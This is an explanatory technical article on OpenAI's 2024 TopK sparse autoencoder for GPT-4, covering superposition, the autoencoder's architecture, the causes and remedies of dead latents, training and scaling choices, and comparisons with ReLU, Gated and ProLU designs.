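# OpenAI's 16-million-latent TopK sparse autoencoder for GPT-4

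## What sparse autoencoders do and what OpenAI released in June 2024

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that takes the internal state of another neural network and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers use it to look for recognisable concepts inside language models, whose raw internal numbers are hard to read. In June 2024 OpenAI announced one with 16 million items for GPT-4, the large language model it had launched the year before. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The 2025 version, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, corrects a sign in one formula and shortens the discussion of changing the autoencoder's settings after training.

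### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token, and it uses the last layer's vector to predict the next token. Each of these vectors is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most other current language models, the layers share a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back in, so the vector after layer ten is the token's starting vector plus everything the first ten layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive structure lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from separate parts. The vector has 768 entries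 in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with public weights. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4.

Reading an activation one number at a time sometimes works but often fails, because a single neuron (one unit inside one of the model's layers) can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron would activate for only one recognisable concept.

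There is even less reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to be interpretable. If someone mixed its coordinates with a linear transformation and adjusted the surrounding weights to undo the change, the model would behave in essentially the same way, but every individual number would mean something different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings and puts the residual stream in the same category. Anything interpretable in the residual stream probably lies along directions that involve many coordinates.

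### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (concepts or patterns) than its activation vector has dimensions. The hypothesis treats each feature as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five,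 arranged as a pentagon.

Packing features this way causes interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature also registers at about 0.31 of its full strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction. This is tolerable if neighbouring features are rarely active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out some of the noise. Larger spaces also have far more room than a plane, because although an n-dimensional space holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

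Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. Barez and colleagues also point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so a dictionary of such features could be very useful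 without showing that the hypothesis is true.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few feature directions out of a great many, it should be possible to learn the directions from a big enough sample of activations. The baseline that Gao and colleagues took over from Bricken and colleagues does this in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

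Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The encoder, on the first line, subtracts a learned offset, b_pre, from x and scores the result against n learned patterns, the rows of W_enc. It then adds a second offset to each score and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output, z, has n entries, one for each latent, and most should be zero.

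The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds back b_pre to get x̂, the reconstruction of the original activation. The set of directions is called the dictionary, though people also use the word loosely for the whole trained autoencoder.

Since n is usually much larger than d, an unconstrained autoencoder could simply copy its input through and teach nobody anything. The training loss therefore has a second term:

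L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, a number that the researchers choose. Training uses no labels or list of concepts to find. The hope is that the lowest-loss way to rebuild activations from a few parts will use parts that people can recognise.

Ideally, researchers would penalise L0, the average number of latents active per token. But as Barez and colleagues explain, a count stays flat when a latent's value changes slightly, so gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks) has no slope to follow. L1 is a workable substitute, but it lowers the values of latents that should be fully active as well as those that should be off. For example, if a single latent has a direction of length one and a correct value of 1, the loss at value a is (1 −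 a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent settles at 0.9 instead of 1.

Gao and colleagues report reconstruction error as normalized mean squared error (MSE), which is the autoencoder's squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean.

These two measures trade off against each other. With more active latents, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation more closely, but each token has more latents to interpret and there is less pressure for each latent to be meaningful by itself. A normalized MSE therefore means little without the corresponding L0. Under an L1 penalty, researchers can only reach a particular L0 by adjusting λ through trial and error. OpenAI's autoencoder instead uses the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latent values on each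 token and sets the rest to zero.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding with an oversized dictionary in 1993, as a way to write a signal as a sum of a few dictionary entries. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary from natural images, and its entries resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. These methods usually run a separate search for every input, which is slow. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the search with a single pass through an encoder that kept only the k largest hidden values. They tested it on pictures of handwritten digits and toys. When k was very small, some hidden units were never selected and so never learned anything, a problem that recurs at GPT-4 scale.

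Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021, and two sparse autoencoder papers followed in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. By an automated score, their latents were easier to explain than single coordinates or the output of older decomposition methods, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into dictionaries of various sizes and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-2 small dates to December 2023, according to *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023), an entry in Neuronpedia's online catalogue of dictionaries.

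All of these models were tiny by commercial standards. On 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, but 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

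### The release of 6 June 2024

OpenAI announced its autoencoder sixteen days later. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes the result as "16 million oft-interpretable patterns". The autoencoder takes its input from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens.

The 16 million figure is n, the size of the dictionary, which the researchers fixed before training. It isn't a count of the concepts in GPT-4, and some latents may match no concept at all. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that many latents remain hard to interpret. It also acknowledged that even good ones describe a single point in the model, so they don't show how GPT-4 computes a feature beforehand or uses it afterwards.

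Along with the paper, OpenAI published its code, a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a web viewer that shows text on which individual GPT-2 and GPT-4 latents activate. The release did not include the GPT-4 autoencoder's weights, and GPT-4 itself is proprietary. Outsiders can therefore rerun and extend the GPT-2 small work, but for GPT-4 they have only OpenAI's reported measurements and the viewer. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a blog post from the same day, the software developer Simon Willison quoted the viewer's notice that only 65,536 features were available, with activations shown on the Pile, a public text collection, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. If that figure applies to the 16-million-latent autoencoder, the public can browse roughly one latent in 250.

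Gao and colleagues say that their results either look qualitatively similar on GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 family or come from only one of the two. Several of the quality tests have figures only for GPT-2 small, so applying those results to the 16-million-latent dictionary takes some extrapolation.

The nine authors included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The project belonged to that team's interpretability group. Willison noted that both men had left OpenAI within the month before publication. In the acknowledgements of the June 2024 version, Gao and colleagues thank them for creating the research environment and David Farhi for supporting the work "after their departure".

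### What would show that the dictionary is good

Good reconstruction at low L0 is not enough to make an autoencoder useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with infinitely many latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but they call such a solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would track quality the way test loss does for an ordinary model, but did not find one. They wanted a dictionary in which people can say when each latent activates, changing a latent has effects consistent with that description, and the latents together account for a good part of what the layer does.

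OpenAI's own tests are similar. Gao and colleagues replaced the model's real activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much next-token prediction suffered, which they call downstream loss. They also looked for single latents that match labelled concepts such as sentiment, checked whether simple explanations predict when a latent activates, and removed latents one at a time to see how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions. Comparisons with other autoencoder designs at matched sparsity, and curves of error against size, only help show whether the training recipe compresses activations efficiently. Reading individual latents gives evidence about their meaning, but the results depend heavily on who picks the latents and the examples. Practical use is another test, and a fair one must include a comparison with a simpler method.

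These kinds of evidence can disagree. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims: that a dictionary recovers the underlying structure, that descriptions of its latents make accurate predictions, that the latents pick out computations the model uses, and that they help with some task. A latent could be useful for steering a model's output without being part of how the model normally produces that output. The survey also grades the support for each claim. A label based on a few selected examples is weak evidence for what a latent means. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts activations on unseen text, including text where the latent should not activate, and stronger still if it also holds up on deliberately chosen near-misses. The claim about underlying structure is the hardest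 to test on GPT-4 because nobody has a true dictionary to compare with the learned one, as researchers do in synthetic experiments.

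## How the TopK autoencoder works and how it was trained

OpenAI's design keeps the decoder of the standard sparse autoencoder, replaces ReLU with TopK in the encoder and drops the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues write it as:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The main training loss is just the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², with no λ to tune.

### One token, step by step

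The subject model processes text in 64-token contexts, the length used in all of the experiments, and the researchers record the residual stream at one layer for each token. In GPT-4 that layer is five-sixths of the way through the model. In GPT-2 small it is layer 8 of 12, which Gao and colleagues describe as three-quarters of the way through, presumably because the numbering starts at zero. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that its activations were specialised for predicting the next token. Early trials on the last layer of GPT-2 small gave qualitatively worse results.

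Next they standardise the activation by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, then scaling the vector to length 1. Transformer layers also rescale the residual stream before using it, so the standardised vector is close to what the next layer works with.

The scaling also gives every token equal weight in training. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation vector of the first token in a context is more than ten times as long as the others. At the same relative error, a vector ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much squared error, so first tokens could dominate the loss without the scaling.

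The encoder then scores this vector against its n patterns, TopK keeps the k highest scores, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those latents alone. Training compares the reconstruction with the standardised activation.

The formula leaves out b_enc, the second offset in the standard encoder. When Gao and colleagues removed it from a GPT-2 small autoencoder, the final error stayed the same and training converged slightly more slowly. Their code also applies a ReLU to guarantee that no latent is negative, but this almost never changes the result. In an online discussion of the paper, they said that even the (k + 1)th highest score is nearly always well above zero, so TopK discards latents that a plain ReLU would keep.

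TopK can also be thought of as a threshold that is set for each token so that exactly k latents exceed it. A simple token therefore gets as many latents as a complicated one, and several later designs change this.

### An example with five latents

Suppose an activation has only four entries: (44, 2, −14, −20). Their mean is 3, so subtracting it gives (41, −1, −17, −23). That vector has length 50, and dividing by 50 gives x = (0.82, −0.02, −0.34, −0.46).

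This example uses a dictionary of five latents with k = 2. To keep the arithmetic short, b_pre is zero and each latent's encoder pattern is the same as its decoder direction. Each score is then the dot product of x with the latent's direction, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
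| 2 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | (−½, ½, −½, ½) | −0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | (−½, −½, ½, ½) | −0.80 | 0 |

The decoder adds 0.80 times direction 1 to 0.48 times direction 2, which gives x̂ = (0.64, 0.16, −0.16, −0.64). The error, x − x̂, is (0.18, −0.18, −0.18, 0.18), and its squared length is about 0.13. Latent 3 would have removed this error completely, but its activation ranked third, so TopK set it to zero.

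Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of latents 1 and 2 to reduce the error. The other three latents didn't affect the reconstruction, so they get no gradient from this token and their weights don't change.

### Why latents die

A latent that misses the top k on every token gets no gradient from the main loss and can stay unused for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues, like Anthropic, count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 2 million latents with k = 32, the average latent activates about 160 times over that span. Dead latents waste memory and computing time, and the reconstruction error is substantially higher when there are many of them.

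*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a TopK latent to die. Its score can be negative on every input, or it can have positive scores that are never among the top k. If every activation looked like the one in the example, latents 4 and 5 would be dead because their scores are negative, and latent 3 because latents 1 and 2 always score higher.

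They trace many of these deaths to activations whose average is large compared with the variation between tokens. At the start of training, each latent's score is the sum of a constant part, which depends on how well its pattern lines up with the average activation, and a part that varies with the token. If the constant part is much bigger, patterns that point away from the average never score above zero, while the few that line up best with it win on every token. Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of per-entry standard deviations. When γ is large, the share of latents that are dead before training begins is approximately:

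Φ(t_k − C/γ), where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 if the check for dead latents uses 100,000 samples. For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, γ is about 15. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the formula gives 98% dead latents. Simon and colleagues measured the same share at the start of training, and subtracting the average activation beforehand brought it below 5%.

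OpenAI's recipe already includes a version of this fix, as it starts b_pre at the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The fix probably matters little for GPT-2 small, because its γ is below 1 and Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents for that model even without centring.

But Gao and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in their tests when they used no remedies. The test they plot used GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and k = 32. An off-centre average therefore can't be the whole explanation at that scale. Simon and colleagues used far smaller dictionaries, and competition among latents to be active is a plausible cause of the difference, since only 32 of the 2 million can be active on any one token.

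### Tied initialization and AuxK

Gao and colleagues credit two remedies for most of the reduction in dead latents. One, which they call tied initialization, is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially uses the same direction to read the activation and to write the reconstruction, as in the example above. From the first step, a latent therefore scores high only if its direction is present in the activation. With separate random starts, a latent could enter the top k and then add a direction unrelated to the input.

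The two sets of weights are tied only at the start and can diverge during training. Cunningham and colleagues kept them equal throughout. In a test on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 latents and k = 32, tied initialization also substantially reduced the reconstruction error. For its TopK runs, OpenAI also scaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions had about the same length as the inputs, but this made no difference with tied initialization and hurt slightly without it.

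The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from. During training, the program keeps track of which latents are dead. For each token, it takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the error that the main autoencoder left behind:

e = x − x̂

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the decoder's output from those dead latents alone. The full loss is L + αL_aux, where α is typically 1/32, small enough that the main reconstruction loss still dominates.

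In the five-latent example, suppose latent 3 is dead and AuxK uses one latent at a time. Its score of 0.36 times its direction is (0.18, −0.18, −0.18, 0.18), which equals the leftover error, so L_aux is zero. A real dead latent would match only part of the error, and the gradient would move it towards whatever the active latents repeatedly fail to reconstruct. If its scores rise enough, it gets into the top k and the main loss starts training it again.

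Gao and colleagues estimated that AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, because it reuses scores that the encoder has already computed. They also found that training was not very sensitive to α or to the number of dead latents used, which they normally set to a power of two near half the width of the activation. At large scale the auxiliary loss was very occasionally an invalid number, and they replaced it with zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

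### How well the remedies work

In the GPT-2 small test with 2 million latents, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell over the rest of training if the autoencoder had tied initialization, AuxK or both. Gao and colleagues found that AuxK eliminated almost all dead latents by the end. The 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 finished training with 7% of its latents dead, or a little over a million.

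That is far better than the 65% in Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the two differ in model, dictionary size and training method. The comparison also doesn't show that TopK itself keeps latents alive, because OpenAI's own ReLU and other baselines had about as few dead latents as its TopK autoencoders, or fewer. For the baselines on GPT-2 small, OpenAI used a different remedy called resampling, which gives dead latents new weights several times during training.

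Anthropic independently arrived at tied initialization and described it in *Circuits Updates* in April 2024, two months before OpenAI's release. With this initialization, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Anthropic had by then tried dictionaries of up to a few million latents.

In experiments on artificial activations with a large average, Simon and colleagues found that AuxK helped mainly by preventing active latents from dying, rather than by reviving dead ones. Dead latents that had positive scores but kept missing the top k recovered at about the same speed with or without AuxK, because the dominant latents' values shrank during training and left room for them. The same process could also kill active latents by pushing their scores below zero, and AuxK mostly helped by preventing this.

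AuxK did nothing for latents whose scores had been negative from the start. Their version applies ReLU before reconstructing the error, so a latent with a negative score contributes zero and gets no gradient. It would not revive latent 5 in the example, which has a score of −0.80. Only a shift in b_pre could revive such latents, and that was slow when the average was large. It is unknown whether a 16-million-latent run on GPT-4 behaves the same way, but these results make the starting value of b_pre look more important than Gao and colleagues' account suggests. They included it without testing it separately.

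Other researchers have since used AuxK on different data, mostly with success. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dictionaries of 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings, the vectors that a search system uses to match queries to documents. With k = 64, adding the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38, though with only three runs the uncertainty on the 38 was larger than 38. With k = 128, the number fell from 1,296 to 184. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) combined tied initialization with an auxiliary loss over 256 dead latents, and found at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 in any run.

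Dead latents are harder to prevent when very few latents are active at a time. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used 512 auxiliary latents in autoencoders for a weather-forecasting model and found that those with low k took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when the dictionary was large. Some of the sparsest still had dead latents when the training data ran out. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, found that dead latents persisted in two later variants of TopK when only about 15 latents were active at a time, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

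OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped the 16-million-latent run before it converged, so the 7% share of dead latents might still have been falling. A latent counts as alive if it activates just once in 10 million tokens, so a live latent may not represent anything recognisable.

### Optimizer settings

The other training choices are fairly ordinary, and Gao and colleagues tested many of them separately. After each step they rescale every decoder direction to length 1. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty needs this or something like it, because otherwise doubling a direction's length and halving the latent's value would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. TopK has no such penalty, so the rescaling is optional. They kept it because it slightly reduced the error in a test on GPT-2 small.

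Gao and colleagues trained with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that divides each weight's average recent gradient by its typical size, so that all weights move at comparable speeds. Adam also adds a tiny constant, epsilon, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Epsilon had to be smaller than usual in these runs because the gradients were very small. Each weight's gradient is averaged over a huge batch of tokens, and each latent is active on very few of them. If a typical gradient is 10⁻⁹ and epsilon has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the step is only about a tenth of its intended size. They used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and even smaller values in some of the largest. Once epsilon was small enough, tuning it further didn't help significantly.

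Most runs used batches of 131,072 tokens, or 2,048 contexts of 64 tokens, whereas previous work had typically used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens per batch. OpenAI chose the larger size because larger batches are easier to spread over many processors. On GPT-2 small, different batch sizes reached the same final error when the other settings were adjusted to suit, but batch size substantially affected runs that aimed for the lowest error on a limited computing budget. If the 16-million-latent run used the usual batch size, its 40 billion tokens amount to about 305,000 training steps.

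Training on GPT-4 required gradient clipping, which caps the size of any single update, to prevent instability at higher learning rates. The GPT-2 small runs did not use it. In every run, OpenAI also kept a moving average of the weights in which each new step counts for 0.1%, which made training slightly more tolerant of high learning rates. OpenAI kept the learning rate constant within each run because lowering it over time did not consistently speed up convergence, though the researchers informally noticed that it reduced the number of dead latents.

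Anthropic's recipe from the same spring shares the tied start and the Adam optimizer but differs on most other points:

| Setting | Gao and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | TopK | ReLU with an L1 penalty, phased in over the first 5% of training |
| Scale of activations | Length 1 for every token | One constant for the whole dataset |
| Decoder offset at the start | Geometric median of a sample | Zero |
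| Length of decoder directions | Always 1 | Free, but included in the penalty |
| Tokens per batch | 131,072 in most runs | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Learning rate | Constant | Linear fall to zero over the last 20% |
| Gradient clipping | GPT-4 runs only | Standard |

The 64-token context probably affects what the dictionary contains more than any other choice. Gao and colleagues list it as a limitation, because 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. They also found that tokens later in a context are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that this is because the residual stream holds more features by then. If so, a dictionary trained on passages of about 50 words had little chance to learn features that depend on a long argument, a whole program or an extended conversation.

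### Running it at 16 million latents

The autoencoder has two large matrices, the encoder and the decoder, which each hold n × d numbers. Even if GPT-4's activations had only 768 entries, like GPT-2 small's, 16 million latents would need about 25 billion weights, and GPT-4's activations are presumably much wider. A batch of 131,072 tokens produces about 2 trillion encoder scores, one for each pair of token and latent.

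Gao and colleagues therefore split the largest autoencoder into 512 shards, each with about 31,000 latents and the matching parts of both matrices. Each shard can score its own latents independently, but TopK keeps only the k largest values in the whole dictionary, so the shards have to exchange their candidates before any of them can run the decoder.

To keep that exchange small, the researchers limited how many candidates each shard could send, using a "capacity factor" of 2. This normally means that a shard can send up to twice its average share. If that is the meaning here, some of a token's strongest latents would be lost when too many were on the same shard, and the result would differ slightly from an exact TopK.

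Pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism, two common ways of dividing up a large model, were of no use here because both rely on the model having many layers, and an autoencoder has very few. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different processors, while fully sharded data parallelism splits the weights across processors and gathers them layer by layer as needed.

The other big saving came from skipping arithmetic on zeros. With k = 32 and 2 million latents, the decoder needs only 32 of its 2 million directions for each token, so an ordinary matrix multiplication would waste nearly all its computation on the rest. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called kernels, that handle only the active latents. One multiplies a sparse matrix by an ordinary one, and the other multiplies two ordinary matrices but computes only the needed entries.

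This shortcut works for the decoder's forward pass and for the gradients of the decoder, the latents and the encoder. The encoder's forward pass still needs a full-sized multiplication, because the program has to score every latent to find the largest ones. For the gradient of b_pre, OpenAI instead summed over the batch before multiplying by the encoder weights. That leaves one full-sized multiplication where a naive program would do six, so the theoretical saving is up to sixfold.

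The encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the computing time, and its scores took up much of the memory. Gao and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest scales. Before starting the big run, they worked out how to adjust the important settings for size by sweeping learning rates on small autoencoders and extrapolating.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

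Anyone can use OpenAI's public code to check the training method on GPT-2 small, but several basic facts about the GPT-4 autoencoder are unpublished. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the width of GPT-4's activations, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of latents to dimensions. It also hasn't disclosed GPT-4's number of layers, so they can't convert "five-sixths of the way through" into a layer number. Gao and colleagues don't report the learning rate of the 16-million-latent run either.

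Gao and colleagues also never state the autoencoder's k, the central setting of its design, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give it either. OpenAI's other experiments on GPT-4 used values from 32 to 512, so k was probably in that range. At k = 32, the average latent would have been active on about 80,000 of the 40 billion training tokens. At k = 512, it would have been active on about 1.3 million, and a person would have had sixteen times as many latents to interpret on every token. In the online discussion, Gao and colleagues said they didn't yet know which k makes latents most interpretable, and recommended training a separate autoencoder for each value of interest.

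## Controlled comparisons of TopK with other activation functions

An L1 penalty shrinks latent values. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, and nothing else in its main training loss favours smaller values. In spring 2024, several other researchers were also trying to fix this shrinkage by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a latent's score into its value. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with two of these designs, Gated and ProLU, and with the standard ReLU autoencoder.

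### Shrinkage

The earlier example of a latent with a correct value of 1 extends to any correct value a. If the latent's actual value is z, the loss is:

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when z = a − λ/2. A latent can't go below zero, so if a is smaller than λ/2, the best value is zero. The L1 penalty therefore switches off the weakest latents, as intended, but it also subtracts λ/2 from every latent that stays on. This effect is called shrinkage, and Robert Tibshirani first described it in 1996.

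Shrinkage gets worse as the autoencoder gets sparser. In the five-latent example from the previous section, the three positive scores were 0.80, 0.48 and 0.36, which are also the ideal values because those latents' directions are at right angles. To switch off latent 3 with an L1 penalty, λ/2 has to be at least 0.36. At λ = 0.8, latent 1 falls to 0.40, latent 2 falls to 0.08 and latent 3 is off. The squared error is about 0.45, compared with 0.13 for TopK using the same two latents.

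A penalty on the number of active latents would not shrink the values of those that stay active. If each active latent added a fixed amount c to the loss, the best choice would be z = a, the unpenalized value, when a² is greater than c, and z = 0 otherwise.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders using a ratio that equals 1 when reconstructions have the right overall scale and is lower when they are too small. For standard autoencoders on a one-layer language model, the ratio was below 1 and fell further as the L1 penalty increased. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model.

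### Activation functions with a threshold

The JumpReLU function leaves a score s unchanged if it is above a threshold θ, and otherwise outputs zero:

J_θ(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Erichson and colleagues introduced the name JumpReLU in 2019, in work on defending neural networks against deliberately misleading inputs. Its threshold can remove weak scores without lowering strong ones, which makes it attractive for sparse autoencoders.

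*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a latent that scores high when its feature is present and low, but not always below zero, when it is absent. If the scores are about 1 when the feature is present and up to 0.3 when it is absent, plain ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false positive. An encoder offset of −0.3 would remove it, but would also reduce the true value from 1 to 0.7. JumpReLU with θ = 0.3 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Training can therefore push a ReLU autoencoder to underestimate its latents even without the L1 penalty, because it can only filter out noise by subtracting from every score.

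Glen Taggart proposed a similar function in *ProLU* (2024). It takes a latent's score m and a learned offset b:

ProLU(m, b) = m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, and 0 otherwise

The offset helps decide whether the latent is active but isn't added to its value. With b = −0.3, a score of 0.5 stays 0.5, whereas ReLU would return 0.2. When b is negative, this function is a JumpReLU with threshold θ = −b. Taggart credits the idea of using a threshold instead of an offset to work on "zero-bias" autoencoders a decade earlier.

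The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in b either does nothing or makes a latent jump on or off, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Taggart suggested two artificial gradients. One copies the gradient of ReLU, and the other is a straight-through estimator, which treats the jump during training as if it had an ordinary slope. Both versions still use an L1 penalty on the latent values, so ProLU improves the encoder's filter, but the penalty still pushes those values toward zero.

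A Gated autoencoder's encoder uses one calculation, the gate, to determine which latents are active and another to estimate their values. Both use the same encoder directions, but each latent has its own scale and offset for each calculation, which adds only two numbers per latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's scores, so it doesn't shrink the values used in the reconstruction.

The gate's on-off decision has no useful slope either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second reconstruction that uses the gate's positive scores as latent values and a frozen copy of the decoder. This trains the gate to detect latents that help reconstruction, but each training step takes about 50% more compute. To allow for the extra compute, they compared Gated autoencoders with standard ones that had 50% more latents. Across three language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated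 version still had the better trade-off and typically needed about half as many active latents for a similar effect on the model's predictions.

A Gated autoencoder with shared encoder directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU with one learned threshold per latent, and TopK is a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token. The three designs differ mostly in how the threshold is set and whether an L1 penalty still acts on the latent values.

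### OpenAI's comparison

Because L0 is hard to set exactly under an L1 penalty, Gao and colleagues trained the other designs with a range of penalties. To compare the designs at exactly L0 = 128, they estimated the others' errors by interpolating between runs. Their settings for GPT-2 small were:

| | ReLU | Gated | ProLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalties tried | 5, from 0.0017 to 0.017 | 5, from 0.001 to 0.02 | 6, from 0.0005 to 0.02 |
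| Learning rates tried | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 51.2 billion | 38.4 billion | 38.4 billion |
| Also varied | Time between resamplings of dead latents | – | Type of artificial gradient |

This was a serious attempt to tune the baselines. Like TopK, they started with their encoder and decoder directions aligned. But Gated had fewer combinations of settings and fewer training tokens than ReLU, so a small difference between TopK and Gated could come from tuning.

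ProLU was hard to compare with the other activation functions because its GPT-2 results cover only very sparse autoencoders. With the straight-through gradient, every ProLU autoencoder had fewer than 25 active latents per token, even when the L1 penalty was small. Taggart had seen the same thing.

Gao and colleagues first compared reconstruction error at different sparsity levels, with the dictionary fixed at 32,768 latents. TopK had lower error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0. They then fixed L0 at 128 and varied the number of latents. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size because its error fell faster. This trend is relevant to a 16-million-latent dictionary, although the comparisons stopped far short of that size.

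How TopK compares with Gated is less clear. The main text describes TopK as "having the best performance overall", but the caption of the 32,768-latent plot calls it "comparable to Gated". The two statements are consistent if "overall" includes downstream loss. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK had lower downstream loss than every other design across the range of sparsity. At L0 = 128, it did less damage to the predictions than another autoencoder with the same reconstruction error. This suggests that TopK roughly ties with Gated on reconstruction error and beats it on downstream loss.

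The captions of the two reconstruction plots don't name the model. The plots probably come from GPT-4 or one of the smaller models built in the same way, because their errors run from about 0.4 to 0.6, the same range as in OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison. OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders had errors of only about 0.06 to 0.3 at L0 = 128.

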